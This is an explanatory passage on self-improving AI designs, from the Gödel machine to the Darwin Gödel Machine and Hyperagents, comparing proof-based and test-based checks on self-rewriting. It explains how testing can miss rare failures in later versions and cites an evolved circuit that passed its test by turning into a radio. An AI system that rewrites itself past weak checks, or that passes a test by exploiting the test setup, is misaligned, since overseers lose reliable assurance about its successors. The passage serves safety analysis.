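Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that requires a proof before it changes itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a problem solver that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility. Nobody found a feasible way to build one before capable agents based on language models arrived, and the systems that followed dropped the proof requirement.

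*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls the demand for proof impractical and replaces it with experiments. The system keeps an archive of programs that write code. In each round, it picks some to modify their own code and tests the results on programming tasks. Programming is a convenient skill to test because a program that gets better at it should also get better at improving itself.

According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a score for a program's "clade", a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve, which was fixed and handwritten in the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

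Löb's theorem doesn't limit these systems, because they never try to prove anything about their successors. A Gödel machine would face the Löbian obstacle whenever the value of a rewrite depended on which later rewrites the new version would accept.

Testing can also miss rare failures. A program that fails in one situation out of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, and a self-improving system may run through thousands of versions. Tests cover only the versions that already exist, so a program's score, or even its clade's score so far, doesn't show which successors it will approve later. A proof that building a successor is safe would cover all of the successor's later actions and all of its own successors, in every situation the theory describes.

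The test conditions may also differ from those in which the program will run. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an evolutionary algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran in 2002 to produce an oscillating circuit. It instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test, but it would presumably have failed in a room without computers. A proof has a similar weakness, because it covers only what the theory describes. A simulation of the circuit board alone would have contained no signals to pick up, so a proof based on it would not have covered the radio.
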